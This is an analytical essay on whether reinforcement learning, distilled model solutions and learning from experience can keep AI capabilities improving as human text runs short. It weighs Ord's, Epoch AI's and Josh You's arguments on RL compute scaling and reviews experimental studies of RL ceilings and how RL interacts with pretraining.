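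DeepSeek then went back to the base model, which had never been through RL, and fine-tuned it on these examples to get R1-Dev3. A second RL stage turned R1-Dev3 into R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | Codeforces rating (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Dev2, which wrote the solutions | 74.0% | 95.9% | 63.5% | 1,687 |
| R1-Dev3, the base model fine-tuned on the data | 78.1% | 95.4% | 64.6% | 1,746 |
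| R1, after further RL | 79.8% | 97.3% | 65.9% | 2,029 |

The base model started at about 16% on the AIME. Fine-tuning on checked solutions brought it level with the model that wrote them, at a small fraction of the cost of the original RL. R1-Dev3's lead of four percentage points over R1-Dev2 on the AIME is weaker evidence, because it amounts to about one problem out of 30 and R1-Dev3 also learned from examples that R1-Dev2 did not have.

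DeepSeek used the same data to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These models showed strong reasoning and outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions. This is a useful way to make cheap models, but it transfers skill from a strong model to weaker ones. To keep progress on trend, the loop has to produce a model stronger than the one that generated the data. That new model must then solve harder problems, and its solutions must help train a still better successor.

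Checked solutions may also help models that answer without long reasoning. Epoch AI guesses that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok-3 was trained on the outputs of reasoning models, because it did well on the 2025 AIME math exam. The Centre for Future Generations says that letting models think longer makes correct answers more likely, which makes RL easier and helps them check other models' work.

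The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that, if the loop works well enough, laboratories might spend most of their computing on writing solutions for future models and much less on serving customers. Epoch AI doubts this because earlier methods of trading training compute for inference compute left spending on the two roughly equal, but it calls its view speculative.

The main objection in 2025 was that nobody had shown the loop working at the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. The pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3 was about 3,400 times as large. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in that larger set, although some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

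Finding enough different problems with known answers is probably a bigger difficulty than the cost of generating the text. A set of examples as large as V3's pretraining data would need nearly three billion solutions, and more solutions to the same problems would add less and less. At R1's price per token, the set would cost about $34 million, which is more than six times what DeepSeek spent on pretraining V3 but affordable for a large laboratory.

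Later evidence is encouraging for post-training. DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 both learned from the outputs of specialist models, so the method has remained in use and spread beyond maths and coding contests. It is still unclear whether checked solutions can replace trillions of tokens of varied human text, or whether the gains continue when the process is repeated many times.

### Learning from experience

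David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own actions and the results. They say that in maths, coding and science, developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. They also argue that more imitation would not be enough, because human data does not contain theorems and inventions that people have not yet thought of.

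They argue that the replacement for human data has to improve as the model does, because a model soon outgrows any fixed method of generating synthetic data. By this standard, the 800,000 solutions behind R1 are useful only briefly, since they record what one model could do at one time. RL meets the standard better, because a stronger model makes better attempts during training and can take on harder problems.

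The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. This thousandfold increase is the best evidence in the paper that data from a system's own experience can outgrow human data. But AlphaProof still started from human proofs, and it worked in a field where software can check every step, which is possible in few other fields.

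Silver and Sutton propose to widen the range of reinforcement learning by taking rewards from measurable results. When an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the model can't learn strategies the expert fails to appreciate. A health assistant could instead learn from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. A second model would combine such measurements into a score that fits the user's request, and would adjust the score over time based on the user's satisfaction. The paper reports no experiment on this proposal.

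Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL fell short. It produced programs that beat people at Go, chess and StarCraft, where a simulator supplied unlimited practice and a clear score, but this success did not carry over to open-ended problems. Training on human text let models handle a wider range of problems. They expect to combine the two approaches, which suggests that human text will remain useful as a starting point even if most later progress comes from experience.

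Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to go further by building a system that discovers all its knowledge from experience, with no pretraining. If that worked, a shortage of human text would hardly matter. Huang and Lin describe this ambition in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which they wrote for Sequoia, an investor in the company.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience also has a limit. An AI learning from the physical world has to wait for events to happen, and even a drug designed with AI needs real trials. They consider this delay a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI self-improvement. It also means time in the real world could become the next scarce input.

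The large laboratories are trying to avoid the wait by building simulated environments where models can practise. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes their bet that models that practise millions of checkable tasks in thousands of these environments will acquire a general ability to keep working through errors and ambiguity for weeks. Whether skills transfer that widely is still an open question.

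Optimists argue that even if models learn far less from each example than people do, very wasteful training can still be worth the money because its one-time cost is spread over billions of uses. Users need the model to learn quickly within a single session, and RL seems to be improving that. A new employee may take six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context (the text it can draw on while responding), it might learn the job without any change to its parameters.

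The essay's own view is more skeptical. It argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. Software projects are easy to copy. Shopping websites block crowds of automated visitors, so developers have to build imitations of them, which the essay gives as one reason models have been slow to improve at using ordinary websites and apps. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times. For work like that, the essay proposes that models learn from actual use. It estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to inference, almost none of which currently improves the model.

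## The case that new inputs only postpone the slowdown

Sceptics accept that RL made models much better after 2024. But they think developers got most of those gains by rapidly increasing the tiny amount of computing they used for RL, which works only until that amount is large. After that, they believe, RL improves models too little per unit of computing to be worth scaling much further. If they are right, the new inputs have delayed the slowdown by a few years.

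### When RL catches up with the rest of training

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that RL compute could not keep growing much faster than total training compute, because it is part of that total. OpenAI had released o3, with ten times the RL compute of o1, about four months after o1, while the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

Suppose RL starts at a hundredth of the compute of the largest training runs. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it multiplies by about 316 in ten months. The largest runs grow by a factor of about 3.2 in that time, so RL closes the hundredfold gap. Closing a thousandfold gap would take 15 months. Once RL has caught up, its compute can grow only as fast as training compute in general, and the next tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four.

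Josh You did not know the size of the gap. He relied mainly on DeepSeek's R1, estimating that its RL used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of its base model's pretraining compute (DeepSeek later reported figures that put it at 5.5%, measured in chip time). The largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much as R1's RL, and RL would take 11 months to grow that much at these rates. Other reasoning models had used far less RL. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed under 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute, but it had first learned from solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so it is weak evidence of how much RL is needed to advance the frontier. He concluded that RL could catch up within about a year and that progress in reasoning might then slow. He based the growth rate on a single pair of models, and he warned that a shortage of good problems might stall RL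 sooner.

The gap between RL and pretraining compute has since closed at some companies. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggests that the company used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. According to Transformer, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals, though some people blame xAI's training methods. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) confirms that post-training its coding model took more compute than pretraining, after a 20-fold increase in RL over the previous version, which used the same base model. Cursor says that scores on its internal benchmark kept climbing, which is evidence against an immediate halt in progress, although the benchmark covers only coding, the field the model was trained for.

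There are no published figures for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In November 2025, Ord thought that their RL had not quite caught up with pretraining but was probably close. If it has since caught up, its growth depends on how fast these companies can add chips. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI computing for a few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation.

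### One score for a long attempt

You's argument concerns only how fast RL can grow. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argues that we should also expect little from each increase, because RL gives a model very little information to learn from. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

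In pretraining, every token carries information. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, each new token provides only about 11 bits. Later in training, the model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits.

In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets one score for the whole attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, the score carries

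−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.81 when p is 0.25 and only 0.08 when p is 0.99. In the earlier example of 16 attempts at one maths problem, four of them correct, the scores carry about 13 bits in total. Ord's rough figure for reasoning models of o1's generation is 10,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, the 16 attempts come to 160,000 tokens, which would offer about 480,000 bits in pretraining.

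Reinforcement learning provides even less information per token when tasks are longer. METR, which tests AI models on tasks timed against human workers, found that o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, when allowed up to 16 million tokens per task. Ord guesses that such an attempt produces about a million tokens. If so, training on these tasks would give at most one bit of information per million tokens, about three million times less than pretraining.

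These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, as Ord stresses, and the real difference may be much smaller. A grader can give partial credit, which raises the ceiling for reinforcement learning. Much of what a model learns from web text is also useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas it always matters whether an attempt succeeded. As evidence that pretraining comes near its ceiling, Ord estimates that GPT-4's parameters take up about 3 bits per token of training data, which matches the 3 bits available from each token. But the size of the parameters measures how much the model can store, not how much it learned, so the match may be a coincidence.

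Developers can also extract more training signal from the same score by giving some tokens in an attempt more credit than others. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that bases each token's credit on how close the choice was between the two leading candidates, since only a few choices determine the course of a solution. Practice attempts also don't always have to be as long as the work the model will eventually do. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some recent models keep improving with more inference compute than they ever used on a task during training. If this becomes common, developers could avoid many of the million-token attempts that make Ord's ratio so large.

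RL has worked despite the low information it provides, and Ord thinks this is because it teaches narrow skills in depth. When DeepMind trained programs on Atari games, for example, practice on one game usually made learning another harder. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so models that improved on one benchmark tended to gain other abilities too. Ord expects fewer of these unplanned gains as training shifts to RL. He offers no measurements of recent models to support this hypothesis, but if it is right, benchmarks overstate general progress.

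### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

Ord's other argument uses the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot the model's AIME accuracy against RL compute and inference compute, both on logarithmic scales. Increasing inference compute by a factor of about 100 raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

The data points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. That is 30 points for inference and about half as many for RL. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, a factor of 100, or four in RL compute, a factor of 10,000.

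Ord then checks the estimate against a chart from the o3 launch that uses a different version of the AIME. The score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, and o3 accounts for the last tenfold increase in compute. The table uses his readings without rounding the slope to exactly half.

| Chart | Rise in score | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
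|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100× | 30 | 100× |
| o1, RL | 33% to 66% | 100× | 16.5 | about 4,300× |
| o1 and o3, RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000× | 15.5 | about 7,400× |

The 10,000 is therefore a round number for something in the thousands, and small errors in reading the charts change it a lot.

Ord also compares models by how many tokens they need for the same result. o3 used ten times as much RL as o1, so if that is worth about three times as much inference, o3 should match o1 with a third of the tokens. OpenAI's chart roughly shows this. GPT-5 likewise needs about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL it used, so Ord can say only that the result fits another tenfold increase. Better training methods may also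 explain part of either gain. If so, the extra RL compute contributed even less than he estimates.

Ord cites two earlier studies, one of them on board games, which suggest that about 1,000 times more inference compute gives the same gain as 100 times more pretraining compute, the usual increase between GPT generations up to GPT-4. Because RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, it would need six instead of three, or a million times more compute, to match a full GPT generation.

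Ord thinks developers had increased RL compute by about a factor of a million by late 2025, and that this had at most doubled the total cost of training because RL started so small. Another factor of a million would multiply the total cost by nearly a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that this would require replacing each GPU with five 200,000-GPU data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

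### How much of the estimate survives

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence is too thin for such a precise conclusion. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and outsiders do not know the details of the training. The missing numbers matter least, because the November version of Ord's paper reproduces a later copy of the o1 charts with relative amounts of compute on the axes, which confirm the factor of 100. Epoch AI's other objections still hold, and all the RL curves Ord had came from one company and one maths competition.

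Better training methods are a more serious problem for Ord's argument. Epoch AI points to a study of RL scaling in which an improved method has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the standard method that DeepSeek introduced. If OpenAI's slope doubled, RL would add as many points per tenfold increase as inference does, and the 10,000 figure would fall to about 100. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over, and RL curves can also flatten as compute grows. But Epoch AI argues plausibly that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. It also thinks that better and more varied training tasks have since improved the slope.

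RL's low information per token does not explain the shallow slope either, as a commenter pointed out in an online discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the essay that preceded Ord's paper. If the score rises with the logarithm of compute and RL is always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, the curve shifts sideways but keeps its slope. The slope falls only if the information per token shrinks during training.

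Ord agreed and suggested that the growing length of attempts could be part of the explanation. During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from about 500 tokens per attempt to about 9,000, growing roughly linearly. When length grows in proportion to the number of attempts, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts, which would halve the slope. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. On that guess, matching a GPT generation would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than a million times as much. Keeping attempts short might reduce the penalty further.

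Epoch AI's account of early RL seems to conflict with Ord's comparison. In September 2025, Epoch wrote that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. On Ord's figures, matching a tripling of pretraining compute would take 27 times as much RL compute. The two may be measuring different things, because much of the benefit of early RL came from letting models reason at length, and Ord counts the extra reasoning tokens as inference.

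RL can also do things that no amount of the other inputs can. Another commenter observed that a model without RL stops improving at some point however long it reasons, and that RL raises this limit. Epoch AI agrees that before RL, many of METR's tasks were out of reach with any amount of inference compute. Ord's exchange rate does not apply to such tasks, because no amount of inference compute can replace RL. Some skills may also be missing from human text, so a developer might give RL most of the budget even if pretraining teaches everything else more efficiently. Small-scale research has not settled how to divide the budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), RL's best share grows with total compute, while in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) it rises at first and then falls.

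Ord replies that the new abilities models gain from RL mostly depend on longer reasoning, which users have to pay for with each use. Epoch AI agrees about the longer reasoning but expects the cost of any given ability to fall quickly.

The factor of a million should probably be set aside, since it multiplies one uncertain exchange rate by another. The factor of 10,000 is a fair description of o1 and o3, but a poor forecast for later methods. You's point about timing still holds despite these objections, because it does not depend on the slope. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it takes three tenfold steps a year. If it grows fourfold a year, it takes only 0.6. At 15 points per step, the yearly gain falls from 45 points to 9, and doubling the slope to 30 points per step raises it only to 18. RL would have to become five times as effective per step to make up for the slower growth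 in compute.

### What would count against a slowdown from 2027

Ord expects a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He estimates that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute. OpenAI could then increase it roughly tenfold again, because it had already pretrained GPT-4.5 with ten times the compute of GPT-4. At the earlier rate of RL growth, both increases would take only eight months in total. His original essay of October 2025, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, allowed for only one more cheap tenfold increase, so he now expects the slowdown somewhat later than he did then.

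Ord's forecast is also more limited than the titles of his essays suggest. He told commenters he was mainly claiming that growth in compute will contribute less to progress than it used to. He expects progress to slow, but allows that AI systems might speed up research enough to compensate, or that someone might find another input to scale.

His argument also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which now looks doubtful. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its base models predict unseen text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss, or prediction error, of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and rapid improvement since GPT-5.3. OpenAI credits the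 acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from OpenAI's method of measurement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a sample of the company's own code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. If the graph is accurate, it supports Ord's account of 2023 to 2025, when pretraining barely improved and RL and inference provided most of the gains. But it also weakens his forecast, because pretraining can again contribute to progress. It would also weaken the case of the strongest optimists about the new inputs, since much of the progress in 2026 would then come from pretraining.

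Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had not slowed by November 2026. That month, nostalgebraist (2024) noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, that the index had been rising about twice as fast since mid-to-late 2024 and had kept roughly to that pace. OpenAI's models produced the acceleration. Anthropic's models accelerated similarly only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale RL later. If so, the steady trend consists of two one-time gains, first OpenAI's and then Anthropic's, and it could still slow once Anthropic's gain runs out.

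A straight line on the index through 2027 would not prove Ord wrong, because he warns that benchmarks that ignore cost may keep rising as developers spend more on each task. A better test would fix the cost per task and include kinds of work that developers have not trained for. Continued progress at the old rate on such a test would be strong evidence against his view. So would a very large RL run whose published curve was much steeper than o1's.

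Weak results in real work would not be enough to show that new inputs only postpone the slowdown. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of the tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This shows that benchmarks can overstate practical ability. But it cannot show that growth has slowed, because it covers only four months and compares growth with a forecast rather than with its earlier pace.

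## Does more reinforcement learning keep paying, and does it need better pretraining?

Ord estimated the returns to RL from a few points on OpenAI's charts, which don't show how the trends continue beyond those points. Around the same time, a group working largely at Meta ran longer experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how a model improves as RL continues. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains level off at a ceiling, whose height depends on the training method and the model.

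### A curve that levels off

The results fit an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, and R is the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) at that point. The pass rate starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A, as compute grows without limit, so the total possible gain is A − R₀. The midpoint, C_mid, is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

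The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Its fitted values are A = 64.5%, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. With these values, the model has made 93% of the possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, since 1/(1 + (10,909/50,000)^1.70) ≈ 0.93.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 20,000 | 74% |
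| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours produces about half of the possible gain. The next tenfold increase adds only about 2% of the possible gain, or at most 1.5 percentage points on the pass rate. Near the midpoint, the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, much like the lines on OpenAI's charts. A slope such as Ord's therefore depends partly on how far along its curve a run is, and it can't show how close the ceiling is.

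Early training predicted later results well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, and results in the second half stayed close to the forecast. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast results at 45,000. When they repeated one run three times, the fitted ceilings were within 1.5 points of their average, so they treat differences under 2 points as noise.

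The forecast for the long run was easier than it sounds, because the model had already made 93% of its gain by the halfway point. The choice of curve still mattered, since a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data. The bigger limitation is that these forecasts extend to only two or three times the compute used to fit them, whereas OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3.

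Khatri and colleagues measured all these pass rates on 1,000 problems held out from the maths dataset they used for training, so the curve describes improvement at one kind of problem. Scores on the AIME also rose, but some runs with small batches (fewer attempts per update) stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

The ceiling also applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of about 52,000 problems. Extra compute in these experiments meant more passes over the same problems. A developer who keeps adding new and harder ones might reach a higher ceiling, so the supply of training tasks matters.

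### What raises the ceiling

Some choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast a run approached it. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had one of the largest effects, raising the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The extra precision helps because the chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. RL updates depend on the ratio between these probabilities, and small mismatches can disrupt training. The choice of loss function, the formula that turns scores into parameter changes, also moved the ceiling considerably.

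After settling on a recipe, Khatri and colleagues tried scaling other parts of the process.

| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches raise the ceiling on performance, but runs that use them need about four times as much compute to reach half of their total gain. A short experiment can therefore make the worse method look better. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has made 79% of its possible gain, while the run with larger batches has made 21% of its own, even though it ends up higher.

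Some choices mainly affected how fast the model learned, including how to average the loss over attempts, how to rescale the scores, and whether to penalise long responses. The order and selection of problems did too, although dropping problems the model had already mastered raised its performance ceiling in one comparison.

The distinction between choices that raise the ceiling and choices that affect speed is less clear once the good choices are combined. Khatri and colleagues took their finished recipe, reversed one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the versions ended up with similar ceilings, even the one without the more precise arithmetic. The improvements evidently overlap, so a developer cannot predict their combined effect by adding up their separate effects.

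These results support Epoch AI's objection that better methods can improve on the returns Ord measured, but they don't show that methods can keep raising the ceiling indefinitely. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had the highest ceiling and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison alone can't show how much of that advantage came from pretraining.

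### Chess models with different amounts of pretraining

Testing the effect of pretraining directly requires pretraining many models and then running RL on each, which is too expensive with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues used chess instead. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in games people had played online. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, the models practised puzzles with a single correct solution, and an attempt scored 1 only if every move was right.

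The RL experiments used four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each with several amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. Most runs ended before the gains levelled off, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rising part of the curve:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, and C is the RL compute. L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the value of R at that reference amount, and g(N, T) is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

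Pretraining affects both terms. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score rose in magnitude from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. More RL therefore did not let poorly pretrained models catch up.

Longer pretraining also made RL more effective. In the fitted equations, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens adds 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and a tenfold increase in parameters adds 0.4 to 1.4. These figures come from puzzles of medium difficulty, because the stronger models were already near their limit on the easy ones.

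Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for the smallest of the four models, because the others weren't trained for long enough. Across ten versions of this 20-million-parameter model, the ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was generally higher for versions with a lower pretraining loss.

Pretraining and RL are therefore at least partly complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. For the smallest model, a fixed amount of pretraining limited what RL could achieve. They are also partial substitutes, since different mixtures can reach the same score. The study did not estimate the elasticity of substitution, so it doesn't establish that the value is below 1, although the ceilings suggest it is.

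### Why the best mix still moves towards RL

Even if RL depends on pretraining, the best mix shifts towards RL as compute budgets grow. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's best share of total compute rose from 5% to 32%. A small budget leaves the model so weak after pretraining that extra RL can't make up for it. As the budget grows, the model starts RL in better shape, and further pretraining improves it less and less.

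Pretraining compute can grow even as RL takes a larger share of the total. Suppose total compute grows from 100 units to 10,000 while RL's share rises from 5% to 32%. RL compute grows from 5 units to 3,200, while compute for everything else, most of which is pretraining, grows about 72-fold, from 95 units to 6,800.

The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues used their equation to find the best combination of model size, pretraining and RL for each budget. RL's share of the budget was about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice and 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was. The exact share mattered little, because nearby mixtures gave almost the same score.

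If human text runs out and nothing replaces it, developers can still do more RL, but they can no longer increase the gains from it by pretraining on more text. A larger model would still help somewhat, partly because it would gain slightly more from additional RL. The chess results therefore suggest that RL can delay the effects of a data shortage, but that pretraining still matters.

Shen and colleagues also tested the pattern on language. They pretrained a model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, then applied the same fine-tuning and RL on maths problems to 14 versions saved at different points in the run. A lower pretraining loss predicted a better result after RL, and the gain from RL grew with the number of pretraining tokens. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to chess, but they used only one model size and did not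 look for the best split of compute between pretraining and RL.

### Does RL teach anything new?

If RL only made a model better at using what it already knew, its dependence on pretraining would be easy to explain. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods do little more than this. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

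A model might solve one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%. If RL raised the first rate to 60% but lowered the second to zero, the average success rate in a single attempt would rise from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first. RL would have made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

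Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

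Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' maths scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model rarely solved, it had produced at least one valid solution to 24. The coding results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

Pass@k understates the practical value of RL. A user usually wants one reliable answer, and a correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. RL also seems to have plenty of room to improve single-attempt success, which remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 across six RL methods. But if Yue and colleagues are right, these gains will eventually run out, and further progress will need a better base model or another source of knowledge.

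Distillation can be such a source if there is a stronger model to copy. A small model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, which suggests it learned something new from R1.

### Rare moves on hard puzzles

Later experiments complicate this conclusion. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 RL steps on varied reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Shen and colleagues cite two other studies from that year. Yuan and colleagues found that RL combined skills from pretraining into new ones, while Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

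Chess lets researchers study the effects of RL closely, because they can measure the probability a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

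In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability more widely, and RL then made the correct move the most likely choice, although another wrong move still had a high probability. Such changes go beyond uniformly sharpening the probabilities the model already had. In a 50-million-parameter model, Shen and colleagues found that the degree of uniform sharpening that best matched RL's effect accounted for only about 17% of the overall change.

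The mixed effects help explain why RL raised single-attempt scores much more than pass@16. The smallest model's pass@16 improved, but the larger models' stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that pretraining largely determines the range of problems a model can solve.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A model that plays the correct move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of finding it within 16 attempts and will almost certainly find it within 256. Shen and colleagues would count a large increase in that probability as a discovery, while Yue and colleagues would say the model could already find the move.

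The distinction matters less on long tasks. By making individual steps more reliable, RL can produce a solution that the original model would almost never have found. Suppose a solution needs three correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right 4% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 15,600 attempts, so even 256 attempts give it less than a 2% chance. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the model will complete the solution 22% of the time.

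RL can't easily start from a success rate of one in 15,600, because nearly every attempt scores zero. The model first has to learn the steps on easier problems or from worked examples. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes collecting more worked solutions for problems the model can't solve, then applying RL once it begins to succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering problems by difficulty can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

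Shen and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about long tasks. During RL, their models considered more alternatives at each point but did not look further ahead. The improvement shrank quickly as solutions got longer. Even after 1,000 RL steps, the 50-million-parameter model rarely wrote out the first four moves correctly.

### How much small experiments tell us about the largest models

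These studies are much smaller than frontier training runs. Shen and colleagues' largest pretraining budget for chess was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. xAI used 200,000 GPUs to train Grok 4. On that many of the chips Khatri and colleagues used, their longest run would take about half an hour.

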